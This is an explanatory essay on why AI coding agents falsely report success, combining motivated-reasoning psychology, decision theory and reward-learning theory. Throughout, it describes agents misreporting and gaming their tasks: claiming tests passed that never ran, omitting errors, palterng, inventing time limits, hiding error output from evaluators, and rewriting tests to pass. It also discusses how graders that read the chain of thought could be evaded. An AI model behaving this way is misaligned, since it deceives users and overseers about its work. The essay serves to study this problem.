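# Motivated reasoning by AI agents about their own task success

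## What it means for an agent to misjudge its own success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. When it stops, it usually writes a message that tells the user what it did and whether it finished. That message is based on a self-assessment, which is the agent's judgement of whether, or how well, it has done its task. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, often enough for researchers to measure the rate, and the pursuit of success may be part of the cause. Psychologists call the human version motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered toward a wanted conclusion and not by the evidence alone.

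In a hypothetical case, a shop's website charges some customers twice for shipping, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds a function that adds the shipping fee every time a customer edits the basket, and changes two lines. It then tries to run the test suite, a set of automatic checks on the code, but the suite fails to start, with an error about a missing database. The agent tries a different setting and gets the same error. It rereads its two lines, then tells the owner that it has fixed the double charge and that all tests pass.

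No test passed, because the transcript shows that none ran. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a transcript in its own testing as the full record of a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. An overclaim is a report of work or completion that the agent's own transcript contradicts. A false success is a claim of completion when the state of the environment shows that the task failed. If the two changed lines happen to be right, the owner's shop works but the report is still untrue, so the message is an overclaim but not a false success.

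The transcript usually contains a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, another language model or a person. No grader measures exactly what the developers want, so a model can earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent might delete a failing test so that nothing fails, or learn to write "all tests pass" because its grader reads only the final message.

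### From the evidence to the report

After the error appeared, the agent gathered evidence about its fix, interpreted that evidence, reached a verdict and reported it to the owner. Distortion can enter at any of these stages. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes real examples for most of them, from work with two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His account rests mostly on one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

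An agent gathers evidence badly when it picks checks it can expect to pass, or stops checking early. In the invented run, it could have set up the missing database, or added an item to a basket and checked the total. Greenblatt found that agents preferred narrow tests of single functions and were very reluctant to test a whole program from end to end, even when he asked them to. He guesses that failing tests correlated with poor reward during training, but says the models may just have poor judgment about testing.

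At the interpretation stage, the agent has the evidence and must decide what it means. The database error may well be a machine fault unrelated to the shipping fee, but that explanation is also convenient because it lets the agent move on. Greenblatt saw agents dismiss tests that had timed out, even though the timeouts were a sign that something in the code was hanging.

When an agent finally judges whether it succeeded, it can treat "no test failed" as "the tests passed". Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this stage in isolation in *Claim Laundering*. They tested decision models, which are fast models that some agents use to choose among fixed options, such as stop or continue, without writing out any reasoning. In one case, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The agent's log records a tap on the switch and a note of success, but the current screen still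 lists the switch as off. The decision model gave stopping a probability of 0.65, and so declared the task done. The researchers built 1,235 such decision points from phone screens, a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, and varied the log and the observation separately. For all four models tested in every setting, the log changed the average decision more than the observation did. When a failed step was logged as a success, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53 to 100 percent of cases.

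The experiments did not vary what the models stood to gain, so they provide no evidence of motive, and a habit of trusting written records would produce the same numbers. But they do show how a mistake at one stage becomes evidence at the next. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also told a language model to be critical when summarising phone steps that had had no effect, yet 39 percent of the summaries reported success. Three decision models declared the task complete in 77 to 94 percent of cases when given one of these false summaries, and in 26 to 48 percent when given an accurate one.

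An agent can judge its work correctly and still misreport it. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent left them out of its report and wrote that the task was done. When he asked about it later, the agent readily described the failure.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda defined "motivation" as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both work through ordinary thinking, by influencing which beliefs and rules a person uses. Accuracy goals lead people to use the strategies that seem most appropriate, while directional goals lead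 them to use those that seem most likely to produce the answer they want.

A study by Kunda and Klein shows the mechanism. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and they first saw him get a perfect score on a sample of questions. Those who expected him to be their opponent rated him lower at history than those who expected him to be their partner. They also attributed more of his score to luck and rated the average student higher, which made his score less remarkable. They still rated him above average.

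Kunda argues that people reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that they searched their memory for only one side of the case, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a term Kunda takes from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. Pyszczynski and Greenberg had proposed that a motive can affect any stage of testing a hypothesis, and Kunda considered her view compatible with theirs.

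Motivated reasoning needs a justification, and the agent's two claims in the invented run differ in how easy they are to justify. "I fixed the double charge" is easy to justify because the two lines look right and the database error has an innocent explanation. "All tests pass" is much harder to justify because the error message appears a few lines earlier in the transcript. If motivated reasoning in agents resembles the human kind, it should be more common where the evidence is rich and ambiguous, so it explains the first claim better than the second.

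Kunda also had to answer critics who argued in the 1970s that self-serving conclusions may simply follow from prior beliefs, since someone who usually does well has good reason to expect that they did well this time. The trivia game avoids this objection because the participants' roles gave them no information about the man's ability. But the objection applies fully to agents. An agent whose fixes usually work has good reason to be somewhat confident before it runs any tests, so its optimism alone does not show that its reasoning is motivated.

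She also conceded that the motive may only affect which question a person asks. Someone who asks "Is my date nice?" looks for confirming examples, as people usually do, and reaches a pleasant answer. Something similar may happen with agents. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes an agent that built a set of questions whose wording leaked part of the solution. The agent displayed a tidy sample and mentioned no problem when asked to show some of the data, but it named the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues.

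A language model may not have wishes, but Kunda's definition of motivated reasoning is easier to apply to one because she declined to say how the mind represents motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* summarises the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a desire can automatically bias how people gather and read evidence, without any intention to deceive themselves. So a model would not need to intend to deceive itself, only to have a persistent tendency to favour one verdict.

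*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) explicitly applies Kunda's definition to language models and distinguishes motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents the process that produced the answer. A motivated reasoner "thinks what it wants to think", and its chain of thought may be entirely faithful to that process. The experiments used one small model and examined excuses for ignoring instructions, so they don't directly show how an agent judges its own work.

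### Four explanations of one false sentence

A false report that "all tests pass" could be an honest error. Suppose the failed attempts to start the suite produced hundreds of lines of output, including an installer's message that its checks had succeeded, and the agent mistook that message for the test results. The agent would then be sincerely reporting a false belief. Over many runs, unmotivated mistakes should occur in both directions, so an agent prone to them would sometimes report a failure that never happened.

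An agent with a motivated belief is also sincere, but the pull toward success helped produce its belief. It accepted the innocent explanation of the database error because that explanation let it finish the task. This comes close to the minimal definition of self-deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), in which some motivation leads a person to hold a false belief despite contrary evidence, perhaps while acting in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

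*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe it. If the agent lied, it knew that the suite never started and wrote the sentence so that the owner would think it had.

The agent may also have no belief about whether the sentence is true. Reports of finished programming work commonly end with words like these, and a model that has learned this pattern may reproduce it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies to language models the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made with indifference to truth. It distinguishes four forms, including the unverified claim, which fits the invented message well, and paltering, which is misleading people with partial truths. Greenblatt describes what looks like a real case of paltering, in which an agent that had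 largely failed to convert a program to a new design wrote that the old versions "remain for backward compatibility".

The same words can have different causes, so wording alone is a poor basis for classifying them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts misleading output by whether it serves a goal, but overconfidence can fall into either category, since it may be a plain fault or a strategy. Greenblatt's testimony is also hard to classify. He writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way. But he also set up a check that let an agent stop only after it had printed a sentence vouching that the work was complete, and agents sometimes printed the sentence when it was false. He calls the statement a lie, though it could equally come from a habit of producing whatever text lets the agent stop.

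His best guess is a mixture he calls apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to try to look successful at the expense of succeeding. He suspects that it comes from a patchwork of drives and rules of thumb that were rewarded in training, aided by motivated reasoning, and doubts that the models are consciously scheming to mislead. Researchers have devised tests to distinguish the explanations, because the remedy depends on which is right. Asking directly may be enough to get the truth from an agent that knows it, but will help much less if the agent has convinced itself that it succeeded.

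### What "belief" can mean here

Three of the four explanations refer to what the agent believes, and it is far from obvious that a language model believes anything. Researchers instead use things they can measure: what a model acts on, what it says when asked neutrally, and what they can read from its internal activations.

Acting on a belief is the most familiar of these. An agent that treats the fix as tested will stop, or publish the code, and an agent that treats it as untested will keep working. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into a numerical test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probability estimates, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. They then supposed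 that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For yes-or-no decisions the assumed link was

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β are fixed for each kind of question. The stronger the belief, in other words, the likelier the action. If a model's answers were a jumble, no value of z would fit them. For highly capable models the fit was good: having estimated z from some of the answers, the researchers could predict the others with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. These were one-off decisions about the outside world, and an agent's view of its own work several hours into a run may be less orderly.

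Asking the model what it believes takes less work. Ren and colleagues ask a model the same factual question three times without any pressure to lie, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge. For the invented run, the neutral question would be whether the test suite ever started. Greenblatt reports that when an agent has just claimed to be finished and is asked whether it completed the full instructions, it typically admits at once that it did not. This suggests the agent knew all along, but the question could also have prompted it to read the transcript afresh.

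A model's answer when asked what it believes also depends on what it has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. The piece of reasoning the model had in front of it accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a given case. Asking the same model in a new conversation may therefore measure a different belief from the one it held during the run.

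Activations are the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Researchers fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from those numbers, such as whether the last step worked. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for the phone screens, using only cases where the log indicated success. They measured how well real successes could be separated from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the three models they could probe, the models' decisions scored 0.51 to 0.61 and the probes scored 0.74 to 0.79, so the activations contained information about the failure that the decisions mostly did not reflect. In the household game and the web shop the probes scored a perfect 1, but so did a classifier given only the input text, which makes those results much weaker evidence.

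An agent can carry information without believing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The signal in the phone experiments is fairly accurate, but it is doubtful that it meets the condition of use, because the decision so often went against it. The invented agent could be in the same position. It stops as though the tests had passed, it would say if asked that they never ran, and its activations register the error, so it is unclear which of these reflects what it believed.

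There may be no good way to say whether an agent that wrongly reports success believes its own report. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that it is at least plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual experiments may fail to track these degrees of belief even if they exist. Philosophers also still disagree about whether people who deceive themselves believe the falsehood or hold some other attitude toward it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

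## When having a goal can distort a belief

If an agent does have beliefs about its work, we might expect the pursuit of success to keep them accurate, because false beliefs lead to worse choices and so to less success. Decision theorists can prove a version of this claim under certain assumptions, but economists, evolutionary psychologists and machine learning researchers have all described situations in which those assumptions fail. These researchers were writing about people or idealised machines, so their theories apply to a language model only if it meets the same conditions.

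### Why a false belief should not help

Suppose the shop's agent must decide whether to publish its fix for the double shipping charge. Publishing is worth 10 if the fix works and −20 if it does not, while leaving the fix for a programmer to check is worth 5 either way. Given what the agent has seen, the chance that the fix works is 70 percent. Publishing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so the agent should leave the fix for the programmer. If the agent persuades itself that the chance is 80 percent, publishing seems to be worth 4 and the choice stays the same. At 90 percent, publishing seems to be worth 7, so the agent publishes and gets 1 on average instead of 5.

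The general argument is just as short. Let p(s) be the true probability that the world is in state s, q(s) the probability the agent assigns to it, and u(a, s) the value of taking action a in that state. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average value under its own beliefs; call this action a(q). With accurate beliefs it would pick a(p), which by definition has the highest average value under the true probabilities. So for any beliefs q,

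Σ p(s) u(a(q), s) ≤ Σ p(s) u(a(p), s).

A false belief can leave the agent's choice unchanged or make it worse. It might lead to a good result in a single case by luck, but it can never raise the agent's actual average result.

Similar reasoning applies to gathering evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews a 1967 proof by I. J. Good that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the argument decades earlier. In the shop example, a free test that settled whether the fix works would raise the average result from 5 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3.5 to get the missing database running.

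The proof assumes that value depends only on what the agent does and what the world is like, so beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to. It also does not cover random error in the agent's estimates. An agent that picks the best-looking of several uncertain options will tend to overrate its pick even if it has no bias. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

### Reward that depends on the agent's own inputs

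An agent that values its own observations can raise its score by changing what it observes, without improving the world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device they called the delusion box. Every observation passes through the box on its way from the world to the agent, and the agent can program the box to alter observations in any way. Their agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, and they differ only in what they value.

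Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1, which it can do because the reward arrives as part of its observations. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it expects to earn 0.9 without the box, that threshold is about 91 percent, but if it expects only 0.2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. So an agent that is failing at its task needs less confidence in a shortcut before trying it.

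An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will also use the box, making it display whatever counts as reaching the goal. An agent that values correct predictions will use it too, because it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent that values knowledge is the exception, because it seeks observations that rule out possible worlds, and it would learn nothing about the outside world from a signal it wrote itself.

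The reward-seeker alters only its reward and can still see everything else, but the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their view of the world, which blinds them to any danger in it. When Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite an agent's code, they concluded that a goal-seeker might look for somewhere safe before using the box, or might work toward its real goal instead.

This condition can hold literally for a language model. Test results are among a coding agent's inputs, and the agent can often edit the tests. If training has left it with a goal that amounts to seeing the words "all tests passed", it could rewrite the test script to print them. But Ring and Orseau's argument gives more direct reason to expect tampering than false belief. Their agents choose the box because they understand what it does, so they are not deceived when they choose it. An agent would come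 to believe the altered result only if it later forgot altering it, which could happen in a long run where it relies on its own notes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes avoiding the problem by defining what the agent values in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs, though this requires the model to be accurate.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

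People also enjoy looking forward to good things. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, asked what a person should believe if this enjoyment counts as part of their well-being. In their simplest case, an investor chooses how much to put into a risky asset in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Leaving out discounting, and using the same symbols as before, the investor's well-being is

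W = ½ Σ q(s) u(a(q), s) + ½ Σ p(s) u(a(q), s).

Brunnermeier and Parker define optimal expectations as the beliefs that maximise the sum of an investor's pleasure in anticipation and the average result of the investor's choice. The pleasure depends on what the investor believes, whether or not it is true. Accurate beliefs maximise the average result, as in the expected-utility argument.

In this model, a little optimism nearly always leaves the investor better off. Suppose the investor starts with accurate beliefs and then shifts a small amount of probability from a bad outcome to a good one. The pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the shift. The investor also buys slightly too much of the asset, but this purchase is still close to the best choice, so the loss is very small and grows roughly with the square of the shift. For a small enough shift, the added pleasure therefore outweighs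 the loss, and the best amount of distortion is usually above zero. That amount shrinks as mistakes become more harmful.

In one example, all the investors face the same asset, which has a true 75 percent chance of doing well. At the price that balances buyers and sellers, none of them believes the true figure. About 78 percent of them put the chance at 82 percent and buy the asset, while the rest put it at 38 percent and bet against it, so all of them are optimistic about their own bet. The model also predicts that people will like lotteries, because a small chance of a huge prize gives them a lot to dream about.

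Brunnermeier and Parker do limit what a person can believe. A person may overrate the chance that their lottery ticket will win, but cannot expect to win without a ticket. Like Kunda's requirement of a justification, this limit is easier to reconcile with the invented agent's claim to have fixed the double charge than with its claim that all tests pass.

The theory applies to a language model only by analogy, because it requires something equivalent to enjoyment, and there is no good evidence that a model enjoys expecting to succeed. One feature of the theory does apply to models. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that sets beliefs as hard-wired, so the investor does not choose to be optimistic and is unaware of any bias. Training could bias a model in the same way if it rewarded optimism separately from results, such as by using a grader that gives higher scores to confident progress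 updates. However, the grader would be rewarding only the wording, so the model could learn to write confident updates without believing them.

### Beliefs that keep a person working

Confidence can be useful as well as pleasant. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) starts from the observation that people often give up on things they had good reason to finish. In its model, a person decides today how much to learn about their own ability, and tomorrow whether to start a project. The project takes effort c, succeeds with probability θ, and brings a reward V the day after if it succeeds. Today the person thinks the project is worth starting if θ > c/V. Tomorrow, the effort is immediate but the reward is still a day away, so the person discounts the reward by an extra factor β < 1 and starts only if θ > c/(βV).

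Suppose the effort lowers the person's welfare by 3, success raises it by 10, and β is one half. The project is worth starting if its chance of success is above 30 percent, but when the time comes the person will start only if it is above 60 percent. Suppose also that the person's ability gives them a 40 percent or a 90 percent chance, with equal probability. If they learn nothing more, they estimate 65 percent and start, for an average gain of 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. If they find out the truth first, they start only when the chance is 90 percent, for an average gain of ½ × (9 − 3) = 3, so they are better off not knowing.

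This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes a single agent with consistent preferences, because here today's self and tomorrow's self want different things. If β is 1, the disagreement disappears and information can never hurt. Even when willpower is weak, ignorance can still do harm, because a person who does not know their ability may start a project that is not worth the effort. Someone who already doubts themselves too much to start has nothing to lose by finding out more, so Bénabou and Tirole expect such people to seek feedback eagerly.

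Bénabou and Tirole use memory to explain how a person can go from not knowing something to believing something false. In their model, a person who receives bad news can, with some effort, make themselves less likely to remember it later, perhaps by dwelling on praise or throwing away a record. But the person knows they do this, so they discount their happy memories and can no longer fully trust good news, even when it is real.

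On long tasks, an agent often writes notes or summaries that closely resemble this kind of memory, and its later steps depend on them. Unlike the people in Bénabou and Tirole's model, the decision models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested did not discount false summaries enough.

Training could also give an agent a motive to make its notes optimistic. If a model tends to abandon hard tasks too early, training that rewards finished work may favour whatever keeps it going, possibly including a high estimate of its chances. But this would explain an agent that says "I can fix this" much better than one that says "I have fixed this", since an agent that believes it has finished will stop. Bénabou and Tirole note that when the result is simply pass or fail, a person who feels sure of passing may be tempted to ease off, and can do better by playing down what they have achieved, which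 psychologists call defensive pessimism. So an agent whose confidence existed only to sustain effort should, if anything, be slow to declare a task done.

### Beliefs that make a claim convincing

Bénabou and Tirole also mention the common idea that the best liars believe their own lies. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) based an evolutionary theory on this idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who believes a falsehood has nothing to hide, so they don't give themselves away as a knowing liar might. Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception also spares a person the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and may reduce the punishment if others discover the falsehood.

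Several of the commentaries published in reply disputed the connection between deceiving oneself and deceiving others. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, suggested that self-deception is useful enough to the individual to have evolved for that reason alone. If so, evidence that self-deception exists and benefits people does not show that it evolved for persuasion. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, objected that the theory ignores the moral discomfort of deceiving others and whether self-deceptive speech is believable. They prefer to explain self-deception as self-signalling, in which people say or do things partly to give themselves evidence of what they are like. This would account for the ritual quality of some self-deceptive statements, and for the gap that observers often notice between what self-deceivers say and what they seem to think.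 If they are right, and if models resemble people in this respect, an agent's repeated assurances that its work is complete would be weak evidence that it believes them.

Harnad (2011) raised an objection that applies more directly to machines. He asked why unconscious robots would misinform themselves in order to misinform others better. He argued that if humans were merely survival machines, there would be no problem of self-deception to explain.

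One possible answer does not require consciousness. Von Hippel and Trivers' argument applies only if a deceiver's inner state can leak out and an audience reacts to the leak. A language model has no face or voice to control, but it writes a chain of thought that developers may read. Suppose a grader gives a low score to any run in which the model admits in its reasoning that the tests never ran but reports that they passed. Training would then favour runs without this contradiction. A model could produce such runs by accepting a convenient explanation early and reporting it sincerely, by avoiding the subject in its reasoning and lying anyway, or by telling the truth.

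This condition could hold for a language model only if someone who cannot check the work itself either inspects the agent's reasoning or punishes apparent lies more than apparent mistakes. If the grader reads only the final message, the agent gains nothing by believing what it wrote. Even under inspection, it follows only that self-deception would be rewarded if it arose, and training could just as well produce concealment.

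### Plans that assume success

In every case so far, a false belief or a false observation brings some benefit. In machine learning, a planning method can produce optimism without any such benefit, simply because it solves the wrong problem. Reinforcement learning normally looks for the actions that lead to the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a family of methods that instead infer which actions one would expect to see, given that everything went well. This turns planning into ordinary probabilistic inference, so researchers can use the many existing inference tools.

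To set this up, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each step that records whether the step was "optimal", and makes its probability equal to exp(reward). The planner then assumes that every step was optimal and works backward to what probably happened. For any possible path of actions and events, the result is

p(path | success) ∝ p(path) × exp(total reward).

This works well when actions have fixed consequences. Every feasible path is weighted only by its reward, so the best path is the most probable. Problems arise when outcomes depend partly on chance.

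An agent can choose between a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and a safe option that always yields 1. The gamble yields 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe option.

| Outcome | Reward | True probability | exp(reward) | Probability × exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble wins | 5 | 0.1 | 148.4 | 14.8 |
| Gamble pays nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

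The gamble's two outcomes add up to 15.7, against 2.7 for the safe option, so the planner prefers the gamble by almost six to one. Within the gamble, winning accounts for 14.8 of the 15.7, which means that the planner treats a 10 percent chance of winning as if it were about 94 percent. (An exponential of a positive reward is larger than 1, so it cannot be a probability, but it works equally well as a weight. Subtracting 5 from every reward would turn the weights into proper probabilities and leave the ratios the same.)

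This distortion is wishful thinking in an almost literal sense, because the better an outcome would be, the more likely it seems. The apparent chance of winning would be 23 percent if the gamble paid 1 and 69 percent if it paid 3.

Someone who hears that a gambler had a very good day is right to conclude that the gamble probably won. It would be a mistake to use that conclusion when deciding whether to gamble, because the decision does not improve the odds. Levine describes the planner as assuming that it has some control over the dynamics, or how the world responds to its actions. He warns that this assumption produces risk-seeking behavior, because one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when terrible ones are more likely.

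The known correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. The planner may change how likely it is to take each action, but has to leave the probabilities of events at their true values. In Levine's equations, this replaces

Q = r + log E[exp(V)]

with

Q = r + E[V],

where r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the situation that follows, E is the average over what might happen, and Q is the resulting value of the action. The original formula values the gamble at log 15.7, or about 2.8. The corrected one values it at 0.5, and the chance of winning stays at 10 percent.

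The corrected planner still takes the gamble about 38 percent of the time because these methods also reward variety in its actions, which is a separate effect from optimism. When the weight on variety is cut to a tenth, the planner takes the gamble less than 1 percent of the time. The correction also depends on holding the right probabilities fixed. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) examines Levine's framework in the harder case where an agent must learn how an unknown system behaves, and favours a modified method called K-learning.

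Language models could acquire this kind of optimism from the way developers choose their training examples. Suppose that an agent's fixes work 60 percent of the time, and that a developer trains a new model to imitate only the successful runs. In every training example, the fix worked, so any statement that it worked was true. The new model may learn to make that statement after every fix, even when it has not yet established whether the fix worked. If its fixes are no better than the old agent's, the statement will be false at least 40 percent of the time. The model can make this error without enjoyment, weak will or an audience. It might avoid the error if the successful runs also taught it to check its work and to report success only after a real test had passed.

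Reinforcement learning with real tools largely avoids imagined luck because the test results come from an actual computer, so the dynamics are fixed even if the developer has never heard of the correction. But an agent's sentences count as actions, including the sentences in its chain of thought that state what it believes. Levine notes that the framework can include a starting tendency toward some actions. The corrected method then makes an action's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward). If a model starts out writing "the database error has nothing to do with my fix" in 10 percent of runs, and those runs earn a reward of 5 while the others earn nothing, the same arithmetic as in the gamble raises the figure to about 94 percent. Holding the dynamics fixed does not prevent this, because the sentence is one of the agent's actions and becomes more common when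 it earns reward, whether or not it is true.

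## How training rewards the appearance of success

Training makes false claims of success more common if they score higher than admissions of failure. Whether they do depends on how often the grader catches false claims and how it scores them.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent has failed at its task and must write its final message. If it claims success, the grader catches the falsehood with probability d and deducts c points. Otherwise the grader accepts the claim and awards 1 point. If the agent admits that it failed, it gets h points. On average a false claim earns (1 − d) − dc, so claiming pays when

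(1 − d) − dc > h.

A grader might catch 60 percent of false claims but deduct nothing for them, and give nothing for an honest admission. Then d = 0.6 and c = h = 0, so a false claim scores 0.4 on average and an honest admission scores 0. The developer can make honesty score higher by awarding more than 0.4 for an admission, or by deducting more than about 0.67 for a false claim. If the developer does neither, a false claim still scores higher on average unless the grader catches every one.

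These thresholds rise quickly when the work is hard to check. If the grader catches only 20 percent of false claims, the reward for an admission has to exceed 0.8, or the penalty for a caught false claim has to exceed 4.

The inequality does not depend on what the agent believes. The agent that worked on the shop's website gets the same score for writing "all tests pass" whether it knows that the tests never ran or has persuaded itself that they did. Training therefore favours writing that sentence but does not determine how the model comes to write it.

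An agent benefits from knowing it has failed when it has time for another attempt. Suppose real success earns a reward of 1, a false claim of success earns 0.4, and a second attempt works half the time. An agent that knows it has failed can try again and claim success either way, which earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will stop and earn 0.4. So this kind of task favours accurate private judgement, even in an agent that misreports it. The advantage disappears if the task is impossible or the agent has run out of time.

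A grader that reads the chain of thought can favor agents that sincerely believe they succeeded. Suppose it catches 90 percent of agents that knowingly lie, because their reasoning reveals the lie, but only 60 percent of those that are sincerely wrong. Without a second attempt, a liar earns an average reward of 0.1 and a sincerely wrong agent earns 0.4. With a second attempt, the agent that knows the truth still earns more, at 0.55.

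The model's starting habits matter too, because training can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If a model makes convenient excuses more readily than it tells plain lies, as Howe and Carroll's small model may have done, it will get most of its undeserved rewards from excuses.

### What a human grader cannot see

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs and say which they prefer. The developer fits a scoring function to their choices and trains the model to score well on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what this method teaches the model when people see only part of each run.

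Let G(s) be the true value of a run s. The evaluator sees only some trace of it, such as a log, and forms a belief about what probably happened. Let G_obs(s) be the value the run appears to have under that belief. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator prefers run s to run s′ with probability

σ(β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses the better-looking run. The usual training procedure assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as if it were G. Given enough comparisons, the best policy by its standard, meaning the best way of acting, is the one whose runs look best.

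If a run's true value is G and an evaluator judges it to be G_obs, the evaluator overestimates the run by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). A policy shows "deceptive inflation", compared with another policy, if it looks better and evaluators overestimate it more on average. It shows "overjustification" if evaluators underestimate it less but its true value is lower, so the agent has given up too much true value to make a good impression.

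Lang and colleagues proved that one or both must appear whenever the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the best policy does not look best, provided that the same run always leaves the same trace. The proof is short. For any policy, averaging over its runs gives

average G_obs = average G + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The best-looking policy has a higher average G_obs than the truly best policy but a lower average G, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Evaluators therefore either overestimate it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

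In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It can install the toolkit normally, or add a command that discards error messages. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the errors.

Suppose a working installation is worth 1, no attempt 0, a failure with visible errors −1 and a failure with hidden errors −2, and that installation works half the time. Installing normally is then worth 0 on average, and hiding the errors is worth −0.5. But suppose an evaluator who sees no message suspects a hidden failure with probability p and otherwise assumes the agent made no attempt. To that evaluator, hiding the errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2p) = 0.5 − p on average, so training teaches the agent to hide errors whenever p is below 0.5. Lang and colleagues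 ran simulations with their own values, and the agent changed its behavior at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. In a companion example, the agent installs a package that prints nothing when the installation works. A very suspicious evaluator assumes from the lack of output that the agent skipped the installation, so the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

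An agent can engage in deceptive inflation without intending anything, or even knowing that it failed. The theorem doesn't cover the agent's own reports, because Lang and colleagues assume that what evaluators see depends only on what happened. The incentive is probably at least as strong in a final message, since the agent has much more direct control there over the impression it makes.

### Apparent-success-seeking

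If this theory is right, models should learn to look successful where their evaluators can see the least of what they do. Ryan Greenblatt thinks something similar has happened to real models. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check tasks for apparent-success-seeking, the tendency to try to look successful at the expense of succeeding.

His agents tended to skip the difficult, hard-to-check parts of a task, then finish with a long list of what they had done, sometimes with check marks. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, they cited time limits that did not exist or said the work was for later. They almost never said they were unsure whether they had done a good job. When they admitted failure, they usually blamed something outside their control.

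These habits fit the inequality, because an agent that attempts a difficult part may fail visibly, while a part it quietly skips may go unnoticed. A different pressure may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Greenblatt suspects that training penalised long runs or cut them off, which would reward stopping early. The agent would then need some reason to stop.

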